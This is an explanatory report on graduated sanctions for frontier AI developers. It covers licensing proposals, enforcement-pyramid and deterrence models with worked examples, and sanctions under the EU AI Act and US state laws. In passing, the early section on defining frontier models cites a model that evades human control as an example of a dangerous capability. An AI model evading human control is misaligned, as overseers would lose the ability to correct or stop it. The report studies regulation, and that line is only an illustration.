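# Graduated sanctions short of license revocation for frontier AI developers

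## Licenses, revocation and the sanctions in between

Graduated sanctions are penalties of increasing severity that a regulator escalates when a breach continues or gets worse. Bank supervisors, aviation authorities and nuclear regulators all work this way to some degree. In artificial intelligence, the idea concerns frontier AI developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A licensing regulator's mildest sanction is a warning, and its harshest is revocation, the permanent withdrawal of the license a company needs to operate. The measures between them range from compulsory requests for documents to caps on a company's growth. A regulator without these measures has to choose between warning a company and revoking its license.

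### Frontier AI developers

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave an early definition of frontier models in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by 24 people from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They defined them as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks) whose capabilities could become dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Their examples included a model that lets a non-expert make a biological weapon and a model that evades human control. They conceded that the definition was too imprecise to write into regulation.

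Lawmakers have since settled on computing power as the test, because regulators can measure it before anyone knows what a model can do. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at more than 10^26 training operations, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold ten times lower. In July 2026 only a handful of models exceeded the American threshold, but analysts expected about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

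A revenue test then narrows the group. California defines a "large frontier developer" as one with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). A federal discussion draft of June 2026 used the same figure, and Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the companies it would cover. The draft's successor, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is not yet law. It would add a tier for "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years.

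The California act and the House bill both treat a company as a frontier developer once it starts training a model above the compute threshold, whether or not it ever sells access. This matters for enforcement because a developer can use a model inside the company (internal deployment) before releasing it, or without ever releasing it.

### What a license would cover

A license is an official permission that a developer needs to train, use or release a covered model. The developer has to satisfy the regulator before it acts, whereas under an ordinary safety rule the regulator penalizes a breach afterwards.

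Anderljung and colleagues discussed two kinds of license. A deployment license would let a developer release a model widely once it had shown that the model met a set of safety standards, much as a drug maker must test a medicine before selling it. A development license would apply earlier, to training itself. They gave several reasons for licensing development, including that thieves can steal a model before its release, that companies already use unreleased models internally and test them on hired workers, and that some models may never be meant for the public. There are a few precedents. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens must register and submit to inspection. Still, they thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked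 inadequate, and feared that imposing it on the models of 2023 would burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, extended licensing to the hardware. Under his scheme, Microsoft, which then supplied OpenAI's computing power, might hold a license for the data center, while OpenAI held one to train a model there and another to release it. He also allowed for a single license covering the whole process, or a release license with conditions on how the company trained the model. In each case, he wanted conditions on security (controls on who can copy the model, protection against insiders), on testing at regular intervals during training and again before release, and on monitoring afterwards. He considered the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new agency as possible issuers but did not choose one. Any of them would need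 technical staff the federal government lacked, and he suspected that speed would matter most.

### What is law and what is proposal in December 2026

The United States, the European Union and China do not require a license to train a frontier model. The EU's AI Act places duties on the makers of general-purpose models but does not make them ask permission first. American state laws require disclosure, incident reports and, in Illinois from 2028, independent audits. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, a summary from late November, found several bipartisan proposals for mandatory federal rules but no federal statute.

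China comes closest to a release license. *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026) reports that companies there must register large language models and generative AI services with the authorities before offering them to the public. Apple gained approval for its service on iPhones in July 2026 and also had to register it for tablets and laptops, which it did by November. The national regulator files the services themselves, while local offices register applications that only call a model already on file. The Cyberspace Administration of China's periodic notice of filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (国家网信办, 2026), lists 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications as of 31 October.

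The Chinese system still differs from frontier licensing in what triggers it. The rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and development not offered to the public, according to Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？* ("Has your company filed its AI?"). A modest customer-service chatbot can therefore need a registration while a far more capable model in internal use needs none. The authorities enforce the rule. A national campaign that began in April 2026 targeted missing filings, among other violations, and in its first phase officials took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products for many kinds of violations.

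In the United States, four proposals come near to licensing without all amounting to it.

- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 that would bar the release of any model above 10^26 operations unless its developer took part in federal testing, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes. The text on congress.wiki sets a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation. The condition is taking part and handing over material on request, which is less than needing an agency's consent.
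- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules in place, and developers would afterwards need federal approval before deployment, according to Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reads it as a permit system in all but name. For companies that evade the pause, the sponsors' own summary, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, promises a "corporate death penalty", the nearest thing to revocation in any of these texts.
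- Under the FRONTIER Act the Commerce Department would license the independent organizations that assess developers, and not the developers. It could also suspend or restrict a model in an emergency, for 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of up to 90.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, outlined legislation on 30 November under which the government could block models that independent testing found unsafe, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports.

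The November elections improved the prospects of such bills, but their passage is still uncertain. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan is already reworking the FRONTIER Act. Democrats will take over both chambers in January with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. Those majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and President Trump has so far resisted calls for more oversight.

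### What revocation would do

In a hypothetical case, a frontier AI company has yearly revenue of $20 billion, or about $55 million a day, and holds the licenses it needs under an invented licensing law. The law requires it to run a set of safety tests before releasing a new model, but it releases one without running them. When the regulator finds out, no harm has come to light.

Anderljung and colleagues noted that a government could license either the activity or the entity, and the harm revocation would do to this company depends heavily on which it chooses. If each model has its own license, revocation removes the untested model and the company falls back on its older ones, which is painful but survivable. If the company itself holds the license, revocation stops everything it sells, including models that passed their tests years ago. Lenders and investors would probably pull out before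 an appeal was decided.

Revoking a developer's license would immediately cut off its customers, who did nothing wrong. Businesses that had built a product on the model would have to rebuild it on a competitor's, if the competitor had capacity. Under Smith's three-stage scheme, revoking a data center's license would also harm every other tenant.

Revoking a license would bring the regulator a lawsuit and end its control over the company, because the duties attached to the license would end too. The model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, would remain on the company's servers, and somebody would have to guard or destroy them. If the developer had published the weights, revocation could stop future releases but could not recall copies already downloaded.

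### Why a regulator with one drastic power seldom uses it

Suppose the hypothetical developer's regulator can only issue a warning or revoke the license, and it finds a clear violation that harmed no one. Closing a $20 billion company over one skipped round of tests would look far out of proportion to a judge and the public, and it would punish thousands of employees and customers for a decision made by a few executives. The agency would also have to defend its technical case against engineers who know the model better than its own staff do, and it could not easily undo the damage if it turned out to be wrong. So it sends a warning letter. The company can predict this, and it will expect another letter the next time testing threatens to delay a launch.

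Even advocates of strong powers accept much of this reasoning. Anderljung and colleagues reserved denial of market access for egregious cases. Their example was a company that repeatedly released models useful to cybercriminals, contributed to billions of dollars of damage and ignored explicit instructions to stop. The hypothetical developer's conduct is far less serious.

Governments sometimes take drastic measures before milder ones. In June 2026 Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The legal basis was export control, not a license to develop AI. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that access stopped on 12 June and returned on 1 July. The administration had already barred the company from the Pentagon in February, however.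 The episode shows that an abrupt halt is possible, but it is weak evidence of how a regulator would treat an ordinary breach.

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed the enforcement pyramid as an alternative to the all-or-nothing choice. Persuasion and advice form its broad base because the regulator uses them most. Each layer above is harsher and rarer, and the tip is revocation or something like it. By default, the regulator starts at the base and moves to a harsher sanction when a milder one has failed to secure compliance. Knowing that harsher sanctions are available gives a company a reason to fix problems early. Braithwaite regards the listening this process involves as more fundamental than the pyramid, and he wants third parties included because a regulator and a company that deal only with each other are prone to collusion. Deciding whether to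 start mildly is much harder when the first breach could be catastrophic.

### The tools between a warning and revocation

The sanctions below run from mild to severe.

| Sanction | What it is | Whom it hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Information demand | A legally binding order to hand over documents or answer questions. | The company's lawyers and engineers, who lose time; executives, if the answers are embarrassing. |
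| Public censure | An official published finding of fault, with or without another penalty. | The company's reputation with customers, investors and recruits. |
| Civil penalty | A fine under civil, not criminal, law. | Shareholders, and hardly anyone else unless the sum is large. |
| Personal sanction | A fine, ban, loss of pay or prosecution aimed at an individual executive. | The person who took the decision, or who should have stopped it. |
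| License condition | A specific new duty written into the license, such as outside testing before each release. Breaking it is itself a violation. | The company, through cost and delay; customers, if releases slow down. |
| Consent decree | A settlement entered as a court order, so that a judge can punish a breach as contempt. A consent order is the version an agency issues. | Present management and its successors, who lose freedom of action for years. |
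| Independent monitor | An outsider, appointed by a court or under a settlement, who checks the company's compliance and reports on it. | The company, which usually pays the monitor and has to open its records. |
| Deployment restriction | An order limiting who may use a model, for what, or with which safeguards, without permanently withdrawing it. | The company's sales, and the customers on the wrong side of the limit. |
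| Growth cap | A limit on the company's size or output that stays until it repairs its controls. | Shareholders, who lose expected growth; new customers the company has to turn away. |

The ranking is rough, and the order can change with the size of each measure. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation equals about 26 minutes of the hypothetical developer's revenue, so a public finding that it skipped its safety tests would almost certainly cost it more. A deployment restriction that shuts off the flagship model for every user is harsher than a growth cap that leaves existing business alone. Monitors usually come as part of a settlement, so a consent decree and a monitor are often a single sanction.

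Most of these tools do not need a licensing system. A legislature can authorize fines, information demands or emergency limits on a model without requiring a license, and a court can approve a consent decree in an ordinary lawsuit. Tighter license conditions are the exception. Without licensing, the equivalent of revocation would be a ban on release or an order to stop training.

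## Why intermediate sanctions should make revocation believable

A threat of revocation works only if the company believes the regulator might carry it out. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite argued that the milder sanctions in their enforcement pyramid make the threat believable, drawing on game theory and on Braithwaite's interviews with people who ran nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies. In 1988, the economist Winston Harrington had reached a related result with a small mathematical model, in which a regulator with modest fines and few inspectors gets more compliance than the fines alone could explain. Both ideas have less evidence behind them than their influence suggests.

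### Tit-for-tat

The game theory came from the political scientist John Scholz, whose *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984) treated enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player gains by cheating a partner who cooperates, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. The company can comply or evade, and the regulator can be accommodating or prosecute. A company saves money by evading an accommodating regulator, and a regulator can get a little more out of a compliant company by prosecuting every slip. If the company evades and the regulator prosecutes, they end up in litigation, which uses up the company's money and the regulator's time.

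When the regulator and the company expect to deal with each other repeatedly, tit-for-tat can lead both to cooperate. The regulator starts by cooperating, retaliates as soon as the company cheats, and resumes cooperating as soon as it complies. A company that always evades can exploit the regulator's goodwill only once, and one that slips but then makes amends avoids prolonged retaliation. The rule is also simple enough for a company to recognize. Scholz drew on Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which tit-for-tat often scored higher than the other strategies.

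Braithwaite reached the same rule by talking to executives. They cared about money, but many also cared about their reputation, the law, and their patients or workers, and which concern mattered most varied by person and by day. Nursing homes agreed to expensive changes even where the authorities never prosecuted anyone, sometimes just because the law required them. Inspectors lost the goodwill of such people by treating them as crooks, but those who relied on goodwill alone could be exploited by homes that cared only about profit. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, who worked in American price control during the Second World War, that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule and 5 percent would try to evade it. The other 75 percent would probably obey if the threat to the dishonest 5 percent was credible.

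Regulators also learn more when their inspectors are friendly. Mine safety directors and heads of nursing would take an inspector aside, explain that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and ask the inspector to insist on it. They talked to inspectors who behaved like advisers, but they had a reason to talk only because the agency sometimes punished people. An AI developer's safety team that had lost an argument over a launch date would be in much the same position.

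Frontier AI suits this theory in one respect, since a regulator would deal with the same few developers at every new model. But Ayres and Braithwaite concede that persuasion fails in a one-off encounter with a company that cares only about profit, because such a company will cheat. A release that a developer expects to determine its market position comes close to a one-off encounter, even if the developer and the regulator will deal with each other again.

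### Why a severe sanction needs milder ones beneath it

Simple tit-for-tat gives the regulator one way to retaliate. Ayres and Braithwaite argue for several, using the example of an imaginary law that covers five offenses of rising gravity but provides only two penalties, which fit the third and fourth. The two lightest offenses go unpunished because the public would think either penalty too harsh. Even the heavier penalty is too light for the gravest offense, so a bold company may profit from breaking the law on a large scale. At least three more sanctions would close the gaps. Ayres and Braithwaite note that overly harsh penalties go unused in criminal law too. They say that where rape carries the death penalty, jurors who think death excessive will not convict, and that where drunk driving means mandatory prison, many police officers decline to make an arrest.

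A company that faces a full range of sanctions finds it harder to predict what the regulator will do. It can rule out sanctions that the courts or politicians would never allow, but it has to guess how likely the regulator is to choose each of the others, and even expensive lawyers cannot help much with that. Ayres and Braithwaite thought this uncertainty gave the regulator room to bargain and, up to a point, to bluff.

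The milder sanctions also change what the regulator has to prove when it finally asks for revocation. If it asks after a single skipped round of tests, it can offer a judge only a prediction that nothing less would work. Suppose instead that the hypothetical developer has ignored an order to run the tests, paid a fine and skipped them again, and then broken a license condition that required an outside tester. The regulator can now list the lesser measures it tried. The developer can no longer claim that it misread the rule, and the two sides have already argued over whether the tests matter. Revocation would also hurt business customers less, because they have had months to line up another supplier.

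Each sanction the company ignores therefore makes the next one easier to justify, and a company that sees this must consider revocation more likely after each refusal. Ayres and Braithwaite add that an agency that gives plenty of warning and enough time to comply before each step up earns a reputation for justice as well as ruthlessness, and other companies in the industry hear about both.

Graduated sanctions don't work if the regulator answers a second breach with a second warning letter, or if every available penalty is trivial. Ayres and Braithwaite criticized the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration for constantly imposing tiny fines with no severe penalty to back them up. The fines annoyed employers enough to destroy cooperation but were too small to deter anyone. A regulator with no penalty heavier than California's $1 million maximum could have the same problem with a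 frontier developer.

A regulator with weak sanctions may try to bluff. Keith Hawkins, who studied British water pollution inspectors in the 1980s, found that they could obtain only tiny fines, so they stressed the humiliation of appearing in court and presented enforcement as unstoppable once it had begun. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that such an image would last long in a country as litigious as the United States. A frontier developer could easily afford to challenge it in court.

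Ayres and Braithwaite called an agency with a gentle manner and enormous powers a "benign big gun" and predicted that the more severe its ultimate sanction, the more of its work it could do by persuasion. The evidence came from a study that sorted 96 Australian regulatory agencies by their enforcement behavior. One cluster included the Reserve Bank, which could take over banks and seize gold; the tribunal that could close a broadcaster by revoking its license; and the regulators who could stop production on an oil rig. These agencies hardly ever used such powers, and they rarely prosecuted.

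Ayres and Braithwaite admit that the study could not measure whether these agencies achieved more than the others. The same pattern would appear if the agencies were afraid of the industries they regulated. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, an early statement of the theory, Braithwaite called his propositions tentative and asked for fieldwork on how regulators come to look invincible.

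Belief in the threat of revocation hardly matters for one kind of company. Some regulators told Braithwaite's team about nursing home owners who resented official instructions so much that they let the authorities close them down. Fines do not work on such owners, so the regulator uses revocation to stop the company from operating.

### What a penalty has to outweigh

Economists have a simpler way to ask whether a threat deters, and Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, survey the field. A company that cares only about money will comply if

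p·F ≥ g

where p is the chance that the regulator detects the breach, F is the total penalty and g is what the company gains by the breach. F includes everything the company loses when the regulator catches it, such as lost customers and legal costs as well as the fine.

Suppose the developer gains $300 million by skipping its tests and launching early, the regulator has a 30 percent chance of finding out, and the total penalty is $600 million. The expected penalty is 0.3 × $600 million, or $180 million, so the company comes out $120 million ahead on average, even though the penalty is twice the gain. To deter it, the regulator would have to raise the penalty to $1 billion or the chance of detection to 50 percent.

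Revocation adds a small chance of a very large loss to the expected penalty. If losing its license would cost the company $10 billion, and q is the chance that the regulator revokes after finding the breach, the expected penalty becomes p × ($600 million + q × $10 billion). That reaches $300 million when q is 4 percent. Without the $600 million, q would have to be 10 percent to reach the same total. Doubling the cost of revocation to $20 billion would add nothing to the expected penalty if it made the regulator half as likely to revoke.

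For a first breach, though, q may well be zero, because a regulator that starts with mild sanctions has more or less announced that it will not start with revocation. The developer in the example would then skip the tests. Once the developer has been caught, the regulator is watching it, so p is close to 1, and the $600 million penalty alone exceeds the gain from skipping the tests again. If the developer's record has also raised q to 5 percent, a repeat would cost it $1.1 billion on average. Graduated sanctions therefore deter a second breach far better than a first one. How far a society can tolerate first breaches depends on how much harm one of them can do, which a later section discusses.

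### Harrington's two groups

American companies in the 1980s mostly complied with environmental law, even though inspectors came rarely and agencies hardly ever imposed fines. Under the simple condition, they should have been breaking the law all the time. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) call this the puzzle of "excessive" compliance. Harrington answered that a regulator can sort companies into two groups by their record and treat the groups differently, so that a company weighs its future treatment along with today's fine.

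Friesen (2001) sets out the model in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*. In each period, inspectors visit companies in a lenient group with probability p1 and companies in a strict group with a higher probability, p2. A company caught violating in the lenient group moves to the strict one. A company that passes an inspection in the strict group returns to the lenient one with probability u, while a company that violates in the strict group stays there. Compliance costs c per period, and the fine is F. The discount factor β is the weight a company gives today to a dollar of cost in the next period. V1 and V2 are a company's total discounted long-run costs when it starts in the lenient group and the strict group, respectively.

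A company in the strict group can pay c and have a chance of p2·u of getting out. Or it can violate, pay p2·F on average, and remain. Paying is cheaper if

c ≤ p2·F + β·p2·u·(V2 − V1)

The first term on the right is the ordinary expected fine. The second is the value of a chance to escape, which grows with the difference between being in one group and being in the other.

Take c = 10, F = 20, p1 = 0.1, p2 = 0.4, u = 0.5 and β = 0.9. Harrington let the lenient group face a smaller fine, but here it is the same in both. Assume that the company violates in the lenient group and complies in the strict one, which the result will have to confirm. Its long-run costs are then

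V1 = 2 + 0.9 × (0.9·V1 + 0.1·V2)

V2 = 10 + 0.9 × (0.2·V1 + 0.8·V2)

The 2 is the expected fine in the lenient group, 0.1 × 20. Solving the two equations gives V1 ≈ 39.5 and V2 ≈ 61.1. The right side of the condition is 8 from the fine plus 0.9 × 0.2 × 21.6, or about 3.9, from the chance to escape. The total of 11.9 exceeds the compliance cost of 10, so the company complies in the strict group, which the fine alone would not have achieved.

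In the lenient group, the same company violates because compliance would cost it 10, while the fine and the risk of a transfer together cost it about 4 on average. When an inspector catches it, it complies until a clean inspection returns it to the lenient group, then violates again. Over time it complies in one period out of three. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, note the irony that the companies in good standing are the ones that cheat.

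The regulator's choices can strengthen the incentive, though sometimes with drawbacks. The table changes one number at a time and keeps the others at their original values.

| Version | Highest compliance cost a company in the strict group will bear | Share of time a company with a cost of 10 complies |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 13.7 | 33% |
| A clean inspection always earns release (u = 1) | 19.4 | 20% |
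| No fine in the lenient group | 15.6 | 33% |
| The company cares much less about the future (β = 0.5) | 9.1 | 0% |

Guaranteed release makes compliance much more attractive, but the company then spends less time in the group where it complies. Dropping the fine in the lenient group helps because it gives the company more reason to return there. The last row is the worrying one for AI, because a developer that believes the next year will decide the contest puts little weight on how a regulator will treat it afterwards, and the extra incentive to comply nearly disappears.

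Friesen also shows that sorting companies doesn't help a regulator that wants full compliance. Companies in the lenient group will comply only if the expected fine there exceeds the cost of complying, as in the simple condition. Harrington's scheme suits pollution, where a regulator can accept companies complying part of the time. A regulator that wants a safety test before every release would have to check every release or raise the fine.

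Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, found another weakness in Harrington's results, which depend heavily on assuming that all companies are alike and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. The results may not hold without these assumptions. Frontier developers differ a good deal in size and revenue, and only each developer knows what a month's delay would cost it. Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory dealing*, explain the original puzzle differently, suggesting that an agency may overlook some violations in exchange for better behavior elsewhere. Gray and Shadbegian note that researchers outside economics put more weight on social norms and company culture.

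### Do people respond as the models predict?

Cason and Gangadharan tested Harrington's scheme on 114 students at Purdue University. Each student chose 61 times whether to comply or violate, for real money. The lenient group faced a 20 percent chance of inspection and a fine of 50 experimental dollars, while the strict group faced a 50 percent chance and a fine of 300. The experimenters varied the cost of compliance (100, 200 or 375, with one very cheap case for comparison) and the chance of returning to the lenient group after a clean inspection (10 or 90 percent). Each round had a 90 percent chance of being followed by another, so players had reason to consider later rounds but didn't know which would be the last.

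Violations rose as compliance became more expensive and returning to the lenient group became harder, as the theory predicts, but the shifts were much less sharp than predicted. In the case that best isolates Harrington's effect, compliance cost 200, the expected fine in the strict group was only 150, and a clean inspection gave a 90 percent chance of returning to the lenient group. Under the model, everyone in the strict group should have complied and everyone in the lenient group should have violated. The compliance rates were 63 percent and 11 percent. In a similar experiment by Clark and colleagues, with different numbers and more neutral wording, the rates were 75 and 12 percent. Cason and Gangadharan could explain the gap by assuming that people usually, but not always, choose the option that earns them more.

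The field evidence they cite points the same way. Helland's 1998 study of American pulp and paper mills found that regulators inspected mills more often for three to six months after catching them in violation, so they did sort companies roughly as Harrington supposed. Eckert's 2004 study of Canadian petroleum storage sites found that inspections deterred later violations, though only slightly.

These studies are about inspections and fines. No one in the laboratory could lose a license, and a student with a few dollars at stake is a poor stand-in for the board of an AI company. The studies support the claim that the prospect of stricter or milder treatment affects behavior, but they don't show whether graduated sanctions make the threat of revocation believable.

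### The critics

Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, accept that the enforcement pyramid improved on the earlier debate over whether regulators should punish or persuade, but doubt that a regulator can always escalate one step at a time. A potential catastrophe may call for severe measures at once. Returning to milder measures can also be hard, because punishment damages the relationship that persuasion depends on, and the constant threat of harsher sanctions may undermine voluntary compliance.

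Ayres and Braithwaite's answer in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) is to keep the threat in the background. They imagine a taxpayer who has made an honest mistake. If the auditor treats him as a cheat, he fights. If the auditor treats him as a decent citizen who misread the form, he apologizes and pays, although both know that the tax office could prosecute. This approach seems right for honest mistakes, but it helps less after a long court battle, when executives and officials may have spent two years accusing each other of bad faith.

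Baldwin and Black also argue that companies often respond more to competition and to the culture of their industry than to a regulator. In that case, starting gently with everyone wastes time, and the regulator would do better to study its companies and begin with tougher measures for those that ignore advice. Ayres and Braithwaite answer that labeling companies this way is unreliable. A company that looks unscrupulous one month may behave well the next, and a cooperative company branded a villain may become one. Later research on Australian nursing homes, some of it by Braithwaite, questioned whether companies fall into neat types.

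On this point, the critics have the stronger argument about AI. They make it mainly for cases where companies are easy to study, and a regulator overseeing only a handful of frontier developers can get to know each one well. Those developers are also racing one another, so competitive pressure may well outweigh a polite letter.

Another objection is that a pyramid does not help with violations the regulator never hears of. Baldwin and Black interviewed about 50 British officials and looked closely at sea fishing, where inspectors saw only a small share of boats and landings, the quota system relied on what skippers chose to report, and nobody could tell how much illegal fishing went on. In the deterrence condition, p is the chance of detection, and a small p offsets even a large F. Ayres and Braithwaite would point to the tips that friendly inspectors collect. These do raise p, but an AI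 developer's use of an unreleased model inside the company could be as hard to detect as fish landed at night in a small harbor.

In 2006, Christine Parker, who studied Australia's competition regulator, described a "compliance trap". A regulator that handles breaches as technical matters to keep companies cooperative fails to convey that the conduct was wrong, and companies treat the penalties as a business cost. If it insists that the conduct was wrong, companies that disagree complain to politicians, and the regulator can lose the support it needs to enforce anything. Patience and fair warning may win some of that support, as the pyramid's defenders can argue, but only slowly, and an AI regulator under a hostile president could lose it before reaching the pyramid's stronger sanctions.

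The Dutch sociologist Peter Mascini objected in 2013 that readers had taken the pyramid of sanctions from Ayres and Braithwaite's book and neglected the rest of its program. The omission matters because the discretion to move up and down the pyramid also lets a regulator go easy on its friends. Ayres and Braithwaite recognized that repeated contact and wide discretion allow both cooperation and corruption to grow, and that the usual cures for corruption, such as rotating staff and writing stricter rules, reduce both. They proposed giving public interest groups a real part in the process and having independent courts hear appeals. An AI law that copied the pyramid without these outside checks would be easier to abuse.

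Braithwaite has since narrowed some of his claims. He came to describe starting with persuasion as a presumption that a regulator may set aside when the danger is serious enough. In a 2006 article on developing economies, he proposed that governments too weak to escalate through their own enforcement pyramid enlist others, such as campaign groups and foreign regulators, to apply the pressure they cannot apply themselves. An AI regulator in a rich country could also be weak in this sense if it had too few engineers to contest a developer's account of its own model. Its most likely allies would be the cloud companies that rent out computing power and the large customers that could take their business elsewhere, but some of these have invested in the developers.

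## What AI laws in force and pending bills allow

A regulator can impose only the sanctions its statute allows. Most AI laws now in force provide for information demands and fines, but few offer many sanctions between a fine and an order to take a model off the market. The hypothetical developer that skipped its safety tests would face very different consequences under EU, California and South Korean law.

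### The European Union's AI Act

The EU has the fullest set of steps. Its rules for general-purpose AI models, the legal category that includes frontier models, became enforceable on 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line. National authorities police most of the AI Act, but only the European Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it does so through its AI Office, as the law firm Orrick (2024) explains. A cautious Commission could proceed in this order:

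1. **Demand information (Article 91).** The Commission can require the documentation that the Act obliges a developer to keep, and any further information it needs to judge compliance.
2. **Evaluate the model (Article 92).** If the documents leave the question open, or if there are signs of a systemic risk (large-scale harm from the most capable models), the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can ask for access to the source code.
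3. **Negotiate (Article 93).** The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue". If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter.
4. **Request changes (Article 93).** The Commission can ask the developer to meet its duties under Articles 53 and 54. It can also ask for new safeguards if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk.
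5. **Request a restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model (Article 93).**
6. **Impose a fine (Article 101).** The maximum is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission has to find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

The European Commission's *Article 93* and *Article 101* do not oblige the Commission to follow this order. It could fine a developer before asking for any change, or ask for a withdrawal without a dialogue. Although these measures are called requests, a developer that declines one risks the same 3 percent fine, as does one that ignores an information demand, gives misleading answers or refuses access for an evaluation.

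The Commission can enforce these powers only with financial penalties, however. Neither article lets it cut off a model whose developer would rather pay than comply. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments when it lists the factors that determine the amount, but it grants only the power to impose fines. A developer that defied a recall would apparently face one large fine and no daily charge.

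Article 93 also has an odd gap. It lets the Commission ask for compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU, but not with Article 55, which contains the duty the hypothetical developer broke, to evaluate its most capable models. To ask for better safeguards, the Commission would first have to evaluate the model and find serious cause for concern. To fine the developer up to $600 million for the same breach, it would only have to show negligence. The only test for requesting withdrawal, the harshest measure, is that it be "necessary and appropriate", though a court would probably expect the Commission to explain why a milder measure would not have worked.

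Article 94 of the EU AI Act gives developers the procedural protections of an older EU regulation on product checks, which a recital describes as an additional safeguard (Springlex, 2024). Under that regulation, an authority must state its reasons and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before it acts. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its answer. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so a developer that appeals risks a larger one. When setting the fine, the Commission must also take account of any commitments the developer made under Article 93 or in a code of practice, which gives developers a reason to settle early.

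Article 99 sets higher fines for some other breaches of the Act. Using AI for a prohibited practice, such as manipulating people in ways that cause serious harm, can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, which would be $1.4 billion for the hypothetical developer. National authorities impose these fines, and a frontier developer would face them for selling a banned product but not for skipping a safety test. A company that misleads a national authority can be fined up to 1 percent of turnover under Article 99, while a developer that misleads the Commission can be fined up to 3 percent under the rules on general-purpose models.

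### American states

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at frontier developers, and all three stop at fines.

California's SB 53 relies mainly on publication. A large frontier developer has to publish a safety framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It also has to report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Under section 22757.15 of the state's Business and Professions Code, the attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a required document, misstates its risks, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and is capped at $1 million per violation. The act provides no formal warning or cure period, and the developer has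 the same protections as any defendant in a civil suit. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalty section applies only to large ones.

The hypothetical developer would therefore risk a penalty in California mainly if its own framework had promised the tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, considers this the central weakness of current law. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, no law in force requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and over two years each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments. Fining companies for breaking their commitments can even encourage them to make weaker ones.

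New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a modest escalation. The version the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed the bar on release and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

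Illinois's SB 315 is similar, and its independent audits, which start in 2028, should raise the chance of detecting a breach.

Texas has a more graduated procedure, but for different violations. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, mostly forbids developing or deploying AI with certain harmful intentions, such as inciting self-harm or crime. Only the attorney general can enforce it. After a complaint, the attorney general can demand information about the system (section 552.103 of the Business and Commerce Code). If that information points to a violation, the attorney general must send a written notice and wait 60 days before suing (section 552.104). The attorney general cannot sue a company that fixes the problem in that time, documents the fix and changes its policies to prevent a repeat.

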